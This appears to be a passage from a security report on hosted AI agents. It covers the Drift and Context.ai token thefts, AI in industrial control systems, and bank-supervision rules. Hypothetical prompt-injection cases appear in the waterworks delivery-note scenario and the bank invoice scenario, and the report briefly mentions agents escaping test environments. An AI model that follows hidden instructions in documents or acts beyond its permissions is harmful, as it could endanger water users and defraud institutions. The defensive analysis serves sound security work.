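Drift is an AI chat product that the sales-software company Salesloft hosts for its customers' websites. According to The Record, customers typically connect it to other systems, including Salesforce, where many companies keep their sales contacts and support tickets. Attackers misused these connections in August 2025. The case is relevant to agent orchestration because an orchestration layer also gives one vendor access tokens for many customers' systems, although Drift is not a multi-agent system and the attackers did not have to deceive a model. Unlike ServiceNow's shared secret, these tokens differed for each customer, but an attacker inside Drift could collect them in one place.

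### From a code repository to customers' data

The intrusion began on 22 March 2025, according to the final summary in Salesloft's *Trust Center*. Mandiant, an incident-response company owned by Google, investigated it. Between March and June, the attacker had access to Salesloft's account on GitHub, a service for storing code. The attacker downloaded material from several repositories, added a guest user and set up workflows, which are scripts that GitHub runs automatically. The attacker also searched for secrets and copied some that Salesloft had stored as environment variables, the settings a program reads when it starts.

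The attacker then entered Drift's AWS environment and took the access tokens for customers' connections, which were issued under the common OAuth standard. CyberScoop noted in September 2025 that Salesloft had not explained how the attacker got into GitHub, and Salesloft's final summary does not explain that or how the attacker got from GitHub into AWS. The attacker could plausibly have used secrets in the code to enter AWS, because Salesloft later replaced the secrets it found in the code, but the company has not confirmed this.

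From 8 to 18 August, the attacker used the tokens to export data from customers' Salesforce accounts. According to Google's report on the campaign, *Widespread Data Theft Targets Salesforce Instances via Salesloft Drift* (Larsen, Lin and colleagues, 2025), the attacker first counted the accounts, sales opportunities, users and support cases, then exported large volumes of records and searched them for passwords, AWS keys and tokens for Snowflake, a data-storage service. Such a search is easy to automate because, for example, the identifiers of long-term AWS keys begin with the letters AKIA. Google's researchers concluded that the attacker mainly wanted these credentials.

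Cloudflare (2025), which runs a network that delivers and protects websites, published a timed account of what happened in its own Salesforce system:

| Date in August 2025 (UTC) | Event at Cloudflare |
|---|---|
| 12, 22:14 | The attacker signs in with the stolen Drift credential and lists the types of data |
| 13 and 14 | The attacker studies the structure of the support cases, the way staff handle them and the limits on automated requests |
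| 16, 19:28 | The attacker counts the cases |
| 17, 11:11 to 11:15 | The attacker exports the text of the cases in just over three minutes, then deletes the export job |
| 20 | Salesloft revokes Drift's connections to Salesforce, but Cloudflare does not yet know that it is a victim |
| 23 | Salesforce and Salesloft notify Cloudflare |

Deleting the job removed the main evidence, but Cloudflare reconstructed the theft from the remaining logs. It also searched the stolen text and found 104 Cloudflare API tokens, which programs use to control a Cloudflare account. Cloudflare doesn't ask customers to put tokens in support tickets, but some had pasted them in while describing a problem. Cloudflare replaced all 104 and found no sign that anyone had misused them.

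The attack could therefore spread in two stages, from Salesloft to Cloudflare and from Cloudflare to its customers. A bank that had never used Drift could have lost a key if an employee had pasted it into a Cloudflare ticket. There is some evidence that the attacker tried the second stage. On 9 August, three days before entering Cloudflare's Salesforce system, the attacker tested an API token that Cloudflare had issued to a customer. The token was invalid. Cloudflare does not know where the attacker got it, but suggests another Drift customer as a possible source.

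### How many organisations, and which ones

Google told The Hacker News (2025) in August that it knew of more than 700 potentially affected organisations. SC Media later dropped "potentially" and reported that the attack had affected more than 700. In September, after Salesloft published Mandiant's first findings, The Hacker News (2025) counted 22 companies that had confirmed an impact. That count is a minimum, since a company that lost only business contacts has little reason to announce it. Google did not explain in its report how it decided that an organisation was potentially affected, and its figure is an estimate.

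The Google report names no victims, so the number of banks, utilities or hospitals among them is unknown. The best-known confirmed victims are suppliers to such institutions. Security Boulevard's *Salesloft Drift Breach Rolls Up Cloudflare, Palo Alto, Zscaler and Others* (2025) lists Cloudflare and two large security companies. Of the three, Cloudflare is the closest to being critical infrastructure itself, because digital infrastructure is one of the eleven sectors in the European directive. But its services kept running, and it found no compromise outside Salesforce.

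On 28 August, Google confirmed that the attacker had also used tokens for Drift Email to read mail in a very small number of Google Workspace accounts. Salesloft had at first said that customers without the Salesforce connection were unaffected. Elastic, a search-software company, had received no notification that it was affected but investigated anyway. It found that its Salesforce data was untouched but that one mailbox was exposed through Drift Email. A customer that waited for the vendor's notification could have missed a similar exposure.

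### Why the requests looked legitimate

Multi-factor login protects sign-in. To connect Drift to Salesforce, an administrator signed in to Salesforce, with a second factor if the company required one, and authorised the connection. Salesforce then issued tokens to Drift, which presented one with each request, so nobody had to enter a password or a code again. The attacker copied these tokens and never used the login page, so a stricter login rule would not have helped.

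Salesforce's access controls also had no reason to reject the requests, which came through its normal programming interface under the identity of an approved application and were for data that the application was allowed to read. Even the large export used a standard Salesforce function for moving many records at once.

A customer could still have noticed some differences. According to Salesloft, genuine Drift traffic comes only from a known list of network addresses, and the attacker used others. Some requests also carried the label "Salesforce-Multi-Org-Fetcher/1.0", which Google classifies as malicious. Of the 20 addresses in Google's report, 18 belonged to Tor, a network that hides where traffic comes from. A security team might well have an alert for Tor, but the intruder in Cloudflare's Salesforce system used the other two addresses, which belonged to the ordinary hosting companies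 AWS and DigitalOcean. Drift ran on AWS, so an AWS address would have looked normal to anyone without Drift's list.

### Who could revoke the credentials

Salesforce had issued Drift's tokens for its own system, so it could block them for every customer. Salesloft could do the same by replacing the keys Drift used to identify itself, and each customer could disconnect its own Drift account. Customers were the least able to act in time, because most had no reason to suspect Drift until the vendor told them.

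| Credential | Who could cancel it | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Drift's tokens for Salesforce | Salesforce or Salesloft for all customers, each customer for itself | Salesloft and Salesforce revoked all of them on 20 August |
| Drift Email's tokens for Google Workspace | Google for all customers, each customer for itself | Google revoked them after it discovered the misuse, which it confirmed on 28 August |
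| API keys that customers had entered in Drift | Each customer, at the service that issued the key | Salesloft asked customers to replace them |
| Keys and passwords in support tickets | Their owner or the service that issued them | Cloudflare replaced 104 of its own tokens |

The revocation on 20 August came two days after the last known export. It prevented further use of the tokens but could not recover the exported data. Customers that had given API keys to Drift had to revoke those keys themselves, and one that missed Salesloft's notice could have left the thief with a working key.

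Stopping the connections caused its own disruption. Salesforce also disconnected Salesloft's main product as a precaution, although Mandiant later found nothing beyond limited reconnaissance there. Salesloft took Drift offline on 5 September and restored it on 16 September, leaving customers without the Drift chatbot on their websites for eleven days. A company can manage without a chatbot, but if a bank's reconciliation agents lost their tokens for that long, its staff would have to do the work by hand.

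### What better-protected tokens would have prevented

#### Short lifetimes

Short-lived access tokens limit how long a stolen copy is useful, but only if the refresh tokens used to renew them are also protected. The attacker had stolen both. The attacker was active in Cloudflare's Salesforce system on five different days, so an access token that expired after an hour and could not be renewed would have ended the attack before the export. A service can protect refresh tokens by, for example, issuing a new one at each use and treating any reuse of the old one as a sign of theft.

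After the breach, Cloudflare began replacing the secrets for its connected services every week. About four and a half days passed between the attacker's first sign-in and the export, so a weekly replacement at a random time would have had about a 65% chance of happening in that period. It would have stopped the export only if the attacker could no longer get into Drift and take the new token. An expiry time would not prevent a fast theft either, since the export took just over three minutes.

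#### Narrow permissions

Narrow permissions would have reduced the loss even if nobody had noticed the theft. Cloudflare used Drift to let website visitors contact the company. If that required only creating a contact record, the attacker could not have used a token limited to that task to export support cases or obtain the 104 API tokens. A company that wants its chatbot to answer questions about open cases has to grant broader permissions, but it could still limit the chatbot to one case at a time.

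Broad, long-lived credentials also seem common in newer agent tools. Help Net Security's *Hardcoded MCP credentials found in public GitHub files* (2026) reports on a Hush Security study of about 82,000 files that connect AI coding tools to other services. Among the exposed credentials whose scope Hush could classify, 53% gave access to an entire organisation, account, workspace or database. Of those with a known expiry rule, 80% did not expire by default. These credentials came from files that developers had carelessly made public, so vendors' vaults may well contain credentials with narrower access and shorter lifetimes.

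#### Limits on network origin

If customers had limited Drift's token to Drift's own IP addresses, Salesforce would have refused the attacker's requests, which came from other addresses. Of the four safeguards, this one would most clearly have stopped the attack as it happened. It also requires no change to the tokens. The vendor only has to provide a list of its addresses, and the customer has to enter them in a setting. Clari/Salesloft, as the company is now called, recommends such limits to its Clari customers and describes them as simple but highly effective.

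An attacker who expected this limit could have sent the queries from inside Drift's AWS environment, which the attacker had already accessed. That would have been slower and riskier, because Salesloft might have noticed large exports passing through its own systems. The customer also has to keep the list of addresses current. If the vendor changes addresses without warning, the connection breaks, and an administrator in a hurry may remove the limit altogether.

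#### Binding a token to its holder

Anyone who has an ordinary access token can use it. A bound token works only with a private key that stays with the program it was issued to. The program signs each request with this key, and the receiving service checks the signature before it accepts the token. If the tokens had been bound, an attacker who copied only the tokens from Drift could not have used them from another computer.

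The protection depends on where the key is stored. If Drift had kept it beside the tokens, the attacker could have copied both. Hardware that signs requests but never releases the key would have stopped the attacker from copying it, though an intruder inside Drift might still have used the hardware to sign requests. Both sides also have to support binding, so a bank cannot introduce it alone. When negotiating with an agent vendor, a bank can ask for fixed network addresses and narrow permissions immediately, and for binding wherever its own ledger or file store can check the signatures.

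### Context.ai and Vercel: an agent platform loses its tokens

The best-documented case from 2026 involves Context.ai's AI Office Suite, launched in June 2025. Its AI agents prepared presentations, documents and spreadsheets, and users could also let them act in other applications. According to Context.ai's *Security Update* (2026), an intruder got into the product's AWS environment in March 2026. The company hired the forensic firm CrowdStrike, informed one customer and shut the environment down.

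In April, Context.ai learned from Vercel, a company that hosts websites and applications, that the intruder had probably also taken OAuth tokens belonging to some Context.ai users. Vercel was not a Context.ai customer, but at least one Vercel employee had signed up with a work account and granted "Allow All" permissions, which Vercel's Google Workspace settings apparently permitted.

According to Vercel (2026), the attacker then took over the employee's Google Workspace account, used it to enter the employee's Vercel account, and from there reached internal systems. There, the attacker decrypted environment variables that customers had stored for their applications, which can include database passwords and API keys. The attacker could read only variables that customers had not marked as "sensitive". Vercel at first identified a limited group of affected customers, then found a few more accounts.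 It closed the incident on 16 October 2026, about six months after disclosing it.

The companies' accounts agree on how the attacker got from Context.ai to Vercel, so that step is fairly well established. It is less certain how the intrusion began, who carried it out and how many customers it affected. Trend Micro traces it to password-stealing malware at Context.ai in about February 2026, but neither company's statement mentions the malware. The Hacker News (2026) reported that someone using the name of the criminal group ShinyHunters claimed the attack and offered the data for $2 million. Vercel estimates that the theft may have affected hundreds of Context.ai users in many organisations, but has not said how many of its own customers were involved.

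Context.ai had shut down the AWS environment, but this could not cancel the copied token for Vercel's accounts, because Google had issued it. An institution that closes an agent product should therefore also cancel its tokens at every connected service. Vercel had no contract with Context.ai for its security staff to review, so requiring an administrator's approval before a new application can connect to work accounts would have been better protection than contract review. Approval is less convenient for employees, but an agent that makes presentations is not useful enough to an employer to justify the risk of "Allow All" access.

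Other attackers took credentials from similar services in 2026. In June, intruders used OAuth tokens from the market-intelligence company Klue to reach its customers' Salesforce data, much as in the Drift breach. *Klue Breach Enables Hackers to Compromise Cybersecurity Firms* (Poireault, 2026) reported that at least five security companies were affected. In October, an intruder entered an old system at OpenCode, which stores customers' keys for AI models so that teams can share them. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenCode Breach Could Affect OpenAI, Anthropic and Google*, OpenCode was already retiring the system, and the attack affected 1.4% of its key-sharing service's users.

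Mittwald, a German web host, hosted a tool server that let customers' AI assistants manage their accounts through the Model Context Protocol. David (2026), in *MCP Security Best Practices After the Mittwald Breach*, reports that an attacker used a flaw in the server to read customers' session tokens and compromised 56 of their projects. Mittwald believes the attacker used AI tools, but its only published evidence is the timing of the log entries.

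## Industrial operators: agents beside control systems

The attackers in the Drift and Context.ai cases stole data and credentials. At a power station or waterworks, an attacker who took over a hosted agent might also be able to affect a physical process. That depends largely on how the agent connects across the boundary between the operator's business network and its operational technology (OT).

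### How operators separate plant and office

Engineers often describe an industrial site with the Purdue Model, which arranges equipment in levels from the machinery up to the head office. CISA's *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), written with eight other American and allied agencies, uses the model to show where AI typically appears. The table applies the model to a hypothetical waterworks that adds chlorine to drinking water.

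| Level | Equipment at the waterworks | Typical use of AI |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Chlorine sensor and dosing pump | Supplies data for training models |
| 1 | Programmable logic controller (PLC), a small industrial computer that sets the pump's speed | Small pre-trained models that detect anomalies |
| 2 | Screens on which operators watch and adjust the dosing | Models that detect early signs of equipment faults |
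| 3 | Historian, a database of readings from the whole site | Maintenance forecasts and recommendations to operators |
| 4 and 5 | Email, purchasing and work orders | Language models and agents, possibly using data exported from the plant |

Operators usually place firewalls and a demilitarised zone between levels 3 and 4. The zone is a buffer network between the plant and the office. An engineer working from home signs in to a jump host, a closely guarded computer, before connecting to the plant network. Some operators add a data diode, a device that lets data travel in only one direction.

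These barriers matter because the controllers behind them are often easy to take over. In SC Media's *Unspecified actors making AI-assisted attacks on critical infrastructure*, John Gallagher of the security company Viakoo says that many PLCs run outdated firmware and have weak credentials.

### Reading, proposing and controlling

Suppose the waterworks hires a vendor whose hosted agents analyse the chlorine dosing. In the most cautious arrangement, the agents only receive copies of the plant's readings and write reports on them. An attacker who took over an agent could not operate a pump, but could read the data. CISA and its partners are most concerned about engineering data such as network diagrams and safety information, which stay useful to an attacker for years. Even short-lived data such as pressure or flow measurements can reveal how a site works, and a model trained on them may retain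 them. The attacker could also make the agent report a failing sensor as healthy, which would delay its repair.

In the second arrangement, the agent proposes a setting and an operator enters it. An attacker might hide a line in a supplier's delivery note claiming that the new chlorine solution is only half as strong as the last one. The agent would propose doubling the pump's speed. If the solution was unchanged, the water would receive twice the intended chlorine. A firewall or data diode could not stop this, because the operator enters the setting by hand and it never passes through either one. To prevent the overdose, the operator would have to test the solution, or the controller would need a maximum setting that nobody can change from the office.

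Direct control removes the operator from this sequence. The agent needs a path into the plant and a credential to write to the control system, and an attacker could use both. Even if the size of each change is limited, small changes can still add up. If the agent may raise the dose by at most 5% an hour, a deceived agent could double it in about 15 hours. The controller therefore also needs an absolute limit on the dose, preferably with a separate sensor that triggers a shutdown.

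### Siemens' industrial agents

On 12 May 2025, at a trade fair in Detroit, Siemens (2025) announced AI agents for industrial automation that extend its Industrial Copilots, a family of AI assistants for industrial work. According to Plant Automation Technology's *Siemens introduces AI agents for industrial automation* (2025), an orchestrator selects specialised agents from a toolbox to solve complex tasks, which makes it a supervisor agent.

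The agents connect the different copilots and automate work across them. Siemens also wants to offer its own and other companies' agents on Xcelerator, its digital business platform, but it called this a "future vision" at the launch. If the platform carried outside developers' agents, an operator would face the risk of tampered updates, as would a bank that uses marketplace agents on agentOS.

Siemens promised agents that execute entire processes without human intervention, but it also said that agents will handle routine processes independently in the future. The productivity gain of up to 50% was an aim too. Launch announcements are weak evidence of deployment, and these statements do not show that any plant lets the orchestrator change a running process.

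A month later, Siemens (2025) described a plan that would put agents closer to the machinery. Its Operations Copilot would "in the future" orchestrate both physical and virtual agents. One of them, Safe Velocity, supervises driverless vehicles in a factory. The copilot would work with it to analyse data from safety laser scanners and monitor the vehicles' speed. Analysing a scanner's data is much less dangerous than being able to override the scanner, so a factory that buys such a system should find out whether the copilot's credentials limit it to analysing the data.

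The buyer also has to establish where the orchestrator runs for the exact product and contract. On a server inside the factory, it could keep working without the internet, unlike one in an outside data centre. The orchestrator may also run on site while its language model runs in the cloud, in which case it could not plan anything once the connection fails.

### The December 2025 guidance on AI in OT

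CISA and its partners give operators four principles:

1. Understand AI, including its particular risks, and train staff to check its output and keep their manual skills.
2. Consider whether AI suits the specific task, or whether established technology would do.
3. Establish governance and assurance, with clear responsibilities, audits and tests away from live equipment.
4. Embed oversight and failsafe practices, so that people can notice a fault and return to conventional automation or manual work.

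Under the fourth principle, operators should know how a system's false alarms compare with its correct ones. Suppose 10 of a utility's 1,000 pumps will fail next month. A model that catches nine of them but wrongly flags 5% of the healthy pumps would produce about 59 warnings, 50 of them false. Staff who inspect healthy pumps all month may begin to ignore all the warnings, including the nine correct ones.

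#### Data flows out of the plant

The agencies prefer designs in which the plant pushes data out and the AI system has no lasting access to the OT network. At the waterworks, a server inside the plant could copy selected readings to the buffer network every minute, and another server could forward them to the vendor. Someone who stole the vendor's token could then read the exported copies but could not use the token to query the historian or the controller.

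This design suits an agent that only reads or proposes. A hosted agent with direct control needs a connection back into the plant, the kind the agencies want operators to avoid. They advise operators to limit such control when no human is in the loop, partly because a problem can escalate before anyone notices, but they do not ban it.

#### Language models and safety decisions

The agencies write that language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" in OT environments, because the models are unreliable and can give false answers. Safety here means physical safety, such as protecting people from a chemical release. This advice is firmer than most of the document, which mainly recommends weighing risks and benefits.

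The rule is harder to apply to office work that affects safety indirectly. An agent that schedules maintenance might postpone the inspection of a chlorine leak alarm by three months to save money. That would be a safety decision, even though the agent never touched the alarm. An operator could keep a list of safety equipment whose inspection dates only a qualified person may change.

#### Demands on vendors

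The agencies want operators to negotiate contracts that specify a product's AI features. Vendors should provide a software bill of materials, which lists the product's components, and disclose where its models run. Operators should control how the vendor uses their data and be able to switch AI features off. They should ask whether the product works on site without a constant connection to the internet or the vendor's cloud.

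Beyond ordinary vulnerability reports, a vendor should also tell customers when it finds signs that its AI can give improper advice or take inappropriate action. ServiceNow did not classify its agents' default trust in each other as a vulnerability, so customers received no CVE alert for it. A contract requiring this broader disclosure might have entitled them to direct notice.

All of this is voluntary, and small operators may struggle to get it. John Watters, chief executive of the security company iCounter, told SC Media that a water utility with 900 employees may have one IT person for everything from email to the PLCs. That person has little time to study a bill of materials or power to change a large supplier's contract. The utilities that most need a vendor's help are probably also the least able to check the vendor, as with small banks.

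### The May 2026 guidance on agents

*Careful adoption of agentic AI services*, by the Australian Signals Directorate and its partners, mainly concerns agents in business IT and refers readers to the December document for governance in OT. It sorts the risks into five groups and illustrates each with an invented case.

| Risk group | What can go wrong | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Privilege | An agent has more access than it needs | A procurement agent can change contracts and approve payments |
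| Design and configuration | The set-up is insecure from the start | A customer-support agent keeps relying on old permission checks after an attacker compromises one of its components |
| Behaviour | An agent acts in unintended ways or follows a malicious request | An agent that installs updates also deletes firewall logs because someone asked it to |
| Structural | Faults spread between connected agents and tools | Agents hand tasks back and forth until the system is overloaded, then accept each other's false answers |
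| Accountability | Nobody can trace the cause of an action | Several agents share a task, and no single log explains the error |

In the procurement case, an organisation gives an agent broad access to its financial systems, email and contracts, and reviews these permissions only when it deploys the agent. Other agents gradually come to rely on its output. An attacker then compromises a minor tool in the agent's workflow and can use all the agent's permissions. The attacker changes contracts and approves payments, and these actions appear in the logs as the trusted agent's.

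At the waterworks, such an agent would run on the business network, separate from the dosing pump's controls. It could still affect the water if it ordered chlorine. An attacker might change the strength in a purchase order, and the plant would receive the wrong solution without anyone having crossed a firewall. An inspection on delivery should catch this if the inspector checks the solution against the plant's own specification rather than the altered order.

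#### How low is low-risk?

The agencies advise organisations to use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks and never to give them broad or unrestricted access. But they acknowledge that agents increasingly support mission-critical work, and for high-stakes actions they recommend requiring both agreement among several agents and human approval. Most likely, they want organisations to start with minor tasks but know that some will go further.

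Applied strictly, the advice would rule out much of what vendors already sell. Entering loans in a bank's core system is not a low-risk task, and even the read-only agent at the waterworks handles sensitive data. The agencies' suggestion to classify actions by impact, likelihood and reversibility is more useful than a general label. An operator can correct a wrong chlorine setting in seconds, as easily as a wrong meeting time, but cannot take back water that has already left the plant.

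Agreement among several agents is a weaker safeguard than it sounds if they run on the same model and read the same document, because one injection may deceive them all. Even different models can share weaknesses, as Dziemian and colleagues showed by transferring attacks between models. The agencies make a sounder recommendation when they insist that designers or operators, never the agent, decide when an action needs human approval.

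### CI Fortify: weeks or months without the vendor

On 5 May 2026 CISA launched CI Fortify, which asks infrastructure operators to plan for running on their own in a crisis. According to TechInformed's *CISA tells critical infrastructure operators to plan for isolation*, they should assume that telecommunications, the internet, vendors and other suppliers may be unreliable, and that attackers may already have some access to the OT network. The initiative's two goals are isolation and recovery. Isolation means disconnecting OT from business and outside networks while still serving critical customers such as military sites. Recovery includes backing up important files and practising how to replace systems or switch to manual work. CISA's planning period is "weeks to months", according to Cybersecurity Dive.

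The Australian Signals Directorate's cyber security centre (ASD's ACSC, 2026) and international partners published more detailed advice on isolation on 28 July. They advise operators to record every connection to their vital systems, including vendors' remote access and cloud services. Operators should then remove dependencies that would stop the plant from running on its own, such as a sign-in service or clock shared with the office. The advice includes a five-step plan for a fictitious electricity company, which the right-hand column below applies to the invented waterworks and its hosted agents.

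| Isolation step | Probable effect at the waterworks |
|---|---|
| 1. Stop remote workers' access to OT | The vendor's engineers can no longer repair the plant's end of the connection from outside |
| 2. Stop remote access to OT from within the company's premises | Office staff can no longer enter the agent's proposals from their desks |
| 3. Cut all connections between OT and other networks | The orchestrator receives no new readings |
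| 4. Cut less important connections to other OT sites | Staff lose some data from neighbouring sites as well |
| 5. Isolate OT completely | The plant depends on its own controllers and staff |

#### Could the waterworks manage?

If the agents only forecast maintenance, the waterworks could return to fixed inspection dates. It might replace some parts too early and miss a few faults, but the water would keep flowing. The bigger problem would be staff time. If the agents normally save 60 hours of planning a week, an eight-week isolation would add 480 hours of work during a crisis.

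If the agents propose the daily chlorine settings, staff must also be able to work out the settings without the agents. For this they need written procedures, recent data stored inside the plant and regular practice. A two-hour annual exercise would hardly show that they could do this for two months.

If a hosted agent controls the dosing directly, the local controller has to take over as soon as the agent becomes unavailable. It could hold the last setting, but that setting becomes wrong when the flow or quality of the incoming water changes. It could instead run a simpler conventional program, which the plant would have to maintain and test despite almost never using it. A plant that let this program lapse would not meet CI Fortify's aim, however secure the vendor was.

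A data diode would not solve the problem, because it might let readings leave the isolated plant but would block the orchestrator's answer from returning. In CISA's scenario, the vendor may be unreachable anyway. Running the whole system on site, including the language model, would be better, but the software might still need to contact a licensing server. Crowell's *CISA's CI Fortify Initiative Signals New Expectations for Critical Infrastructure Resilience*, a law firm's commentary, mentions such servers among the dependencies operators should identify for recovery. An isolated system also misses security updates, as ASD's ACSC acknowledges.

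Reconnecting is also risky because the vendor's system might have stored instructions while the connection was down, based on readings that are now weeks old. The plant should delete those instructions, replace the agent's credentials and return the agent to read-only operation until someone has compared its advice with current conditions.

CI Fortify is therefore compatible with hosted agents whose work the plant can postpone or do by hand for months. An operator that cannot meet its minimum service without the orchestrator needs to remove that dependency.

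#### What isolation cannot do

Cutting the connections does not remove an attacker who is already inside. Duncan Greatwood, chief executive of Xage Security, raised this objection in Infosecurity Magazine's *CISA Urges Critical Infrastructure Providers to Make Plans to Remain Operational*, noting that attackers often move through trusted connections or stolen credentials well before a crisis begins. A CISA test partly supports him. Bennet (2026) reports in *CISA Rolls Out Red Team Advisory to Sharpen Cyber Defense Practices* that CISA staff simulated attacks on two infrastructure organisations at their request. At one, they moved across the network without the security team noticing. The other caught the first intrusion. Two volunteers are too few for a general estimate, but the first result shows that an operator might isolate its plant with an intruder still in it.

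An attacker could still damage an isolated plant, but only through software they had already left inside it. Operators therefore also need barriers within the plant. According to ExecutiveGov, the US National Security Agency recommended in October 2026 that owners of OT in defence and national security continuously verify users, devices and communications, on the assumption that an attacker may already be inside.

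### Attackers with their own agents

On 30 November 2026 CISA issued an alert about agentic offensive frameworks, programs that use language models to automate parts of a cyberattack. These are the attackers' own agents, so even an institution that uses no AI can be a target. MeriTalk reports that CISA had responded to numerous incidents at federal agencies, state and local governments, and infrastructure organisations, but gave no number. The alert names five frameworks, including ARTEX, which the FBI had warned about on 13 November.

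CISA's main finding is that these frameworks use familiar techniques against familiar weaknesses but work faster and reach more targets. It therefore recommends conventional defenses: exposing fewer systems to the internet, updating quickly, using phishing-resistant logins, limiting permissions and segmenting networks. It also advises keeping logs on a separate platform that attackers cannot alter.

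Attackers can act before a person decides to isolate a system. An executive at the security company Elastic told MeriTalk that, in his company's research, attackers used stolen credentials an average of eight minutes after the initial infection. In Help Net Security's *ARTEX, Cairn and friends*, Florian Roth of Nextron Systems says the decision to take a production system offline can take an hour. Both men work for companies that sell security products, and neither figure comes from a study of industrial plants. Still, the figures support the advice of ASD's ACSC to define the trigger for each isolation step in advance. A night-shift operator could then cut the vendor's connection without first finding a manager.

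Roth also expects that being small or unusual will protect operators less than it used to. Skilled attackers used to concentrate on valuable targets, but agents can examine a small utility's custom software and forgotten web pages with little effort. He concludes that operators should have to justify every vendor integration. By that standard, the waterworks might keep a connection that prevents pump failures and remove one that only produces a weekly summary.

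### Physical disruption so far

The documents of December 2025, May 2026 and July 2026 describe no case in which an institution's own AI agents caused a physical disruption, and their agent scenarios are hypothetical. In the industrial disruptions that American agencies reported in 2026, attackers used controllers they could reach from the internet.

*Federal Agencies Update Warning on Iranian Cyber Actors Targeting PLCs* (Edwards, 2026) reports that attackers linked to Iran had disrupted PLCs in several sectors, interrupting operations and causing financial losses. TechRadar's *Hackers are using “evolved” capabilities in AI-generated malware* reports that an attack that same month affected the OT of 30 community water systems in Minnesota, with signs of Iranian involvement.

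On 19 August, five American agencies warned of ongoing attacks on Siemens S7 controllers, in which the attackers used scripts they had developed with the help of AI. They disguised their software as monitoring tools. Staff at a plant that regularly installs new connectors for AI products could easily mistake such a program for one of them.

Leo Simonovich of Siemens Energy, a supplier to the power industry, argues in POWER that infrastructure operators should treat the 2026 incidents in which AI agents escaped from test environments as near-misses. The comparison is fair in terms of the agents' abilities, but none of the incidents he discusses involved an agent that a plant had connected to its own equipment.

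The lack of documented cases is only moderately reassuring. Language models mostly run on the business network, so such an accident may have had few chances to happen. Some cases might also go unrecognised. If an operator at the waterworks approved a deceived agent's proposal, the control system would record that the operator had entered the wrong dose. Investigators would probably call it human error unless they also obtained the agent's log from the vendor.

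## Bank supervision, DORA and contracts: who is responsible

When a hosted agent causes a loss, it is easy to confuse who had to prevent the failure, who answers to the supervisor for it, and who pays. These are often not the same party. For example, a supervisor may hold a bank to account for a fault in the vendor's software, and the contract may leave the bank with most of the loss.

Suppose a mid-sized bank uses a vendor's hosted agent to pay the bank's suppliers. A fraudster emails an invoice that looks like one from the contractor renovating the bank's branches. The fraudster uses hidden text at the foot of the invoice to tell the agent that the contractor has a new bank account and that the finance director has approved the change. The agent updates the contractor's record and sends $400,000 to the fraudster. Nobody has broken into the bank or the vendor, and every system is still running.

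### American guidance on outside suppliers

The Federal Reserve, the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, issued joint guidance in June 2023 on banks' relationships with third parties. It covers planning, due diligence, contract negotiation, monitoring and termination. Its central principle is that a bank remains responsible for carrying out an activity safely and lawfully when it hires another company to do it. It also lists matters to consider in the contract, including subcontractors, audits, incident notice and whether a cap on the vendor's liability is in proportion to the bank's possible loss. The guidance does not have the force of law.

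Banks and their suppliers are still discussing how well this approach works. *Joint Trade TPRM Roundtable* (Consumer Bankers Association, 2026) reports that the trade group reviewed the existing guidance with its members and brought banks together with cloud and generative AI providers. *9 seconds*, a blog post by mhsu2112, raises a more basic objection, arguing that the rules should depend on an agent's autonomy instead of the label "third-party vendor". The 2023 guidance asks for more care with critical activities, but how critical an activity is doesn't measure how autonomous the agent is. Paying the bank's renovation bills is a minor activity, yet the agent doing it may have a credential that can move large sums.

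Under the Bank Service Company Act, the federal banking agencies may also directly examine companies that perform certain services for banks, such as the large suppliers of core banking systems. The credit union regulator lost a similar power when a temporary law lapsed at the end of 2001, and it has asked Congress to restore it. The supervisor of a credit union that uses agentOS therefore has less access to Fiserv than a bank's supervisor has.

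A separate American rule from 2021 requires banks to report serious computer-security incidents to their regulator within 36 hours. Their service providers must notify them as soon as possible of an incident that disrupts a covered service for four hours or more. An outage of the invoice agent could meet this test, but the payment to the fraudster probably would not, because the agent kept working. The vendor could therefore see the injected text in its logs and have no duty under this rule to tell the bank, though the contract could require notice of harmful actions as well.

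### What the model-risk guidance of April 2026 leaves out

Model risk is the risk of loss from relying on a faulty quantitative model or misusing a sound one. On 17 April 2026 the three agencies replaced their guidance on it, most of which dated from 2011. OCC's *Model Risk Management* (Bulletin 2026-13, 2026) describes a model as using statistical, economic or financial theories to turn input data into quantitative estimates. The agencies excluded generative and agentic AI because it is "novel and rapidly evolving". They expected the guidance to matter most to banks with more than $30 billion in assets, and said they would request information on banks' use of AI.

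The model risk guidance covers only part of some products. If a lending agent uses a conventional credit-scoring model, the guidance covers that model but not the agent that acts on the score. An American Banker opinion article, *Regulators' guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered* (2026), objected that regulators had left bankers to sort out agentic AI for themselves.

Agents remained subject to supervision despite the exclusion. Tolomia (2026), citing Reuters, wrote that the OCC and the Federal Reserve had made AI a topic in every routine bank examination. The examiners were mainly collecting facts and had not prescribed specific practices.

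### The OCC's "Super Intelligence" framework

The OCC partly filled the gap on 4 November 2026 with Bulletin 2026-54, OCC's *Super Intelligence* (2026), and a framework for its examiners. The term "super intelligence" follows an executive order and covers the technologies that American law previously called artificial intelligence, so it does not imply that a bank's system is more intelligent than its staff.

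In the framework itself, OCC (2026) sets out sixteen components in six pillars. The right-hand column applies the pillars to the invoice agent.

| Pillar | What examiners consider | Question about the invoice agent |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | The actions an agent may carry out | May it change a supplier's account number, or only pay accounts already on file? |
| Risk | The consequences of an unsuitable output or action | How much could it send to the wrong account? |
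| Control | Safeguards against unauthorized or unsafe actions | Does anything outside the model check a new account? |
| Oversight | Who monitors the agent and who is accountable for it | Which employee sees the changes it makes? |
| Resilience | How the bank detects, contains and recovers from failures | Can staff stop the agent and pay suppliers by hand? |
| Assurance | Evidence that the controls still work | Has anyone tested it with injected invoices since the last update? |

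The principle behind the pillars is that stronger controls may be appropriate where an agent's failure or misuse would do more damage, and that the agent's technical sophistication matters less. In the OCC's example, a simple rules-based agent that can initiate transactions may be riskier than an advanced model that only helps staff draft internal documents.

#### Four risk tiers

The framework also has four illustrative tiers, which Crowell & Moring's *OCC’s AI Examiner Framework* (2026) reproduces. A human "in the loop" approves an action before it happens, while a human "on the loop" watches the agent and can intervene.

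| Tier | Typical features | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| 1, critical | Acts directly with some or full autonomy, has a high impact, and is hard or impossible to reverse | Autonomous payment agent, real-time credit decisions, release of fraud holds |
| 2, high | Acts directly or strongly influences decisions, with a human on the loop | AI-assisted underwriting, handling of money-laundering alerts, messages an agent sends to customers |
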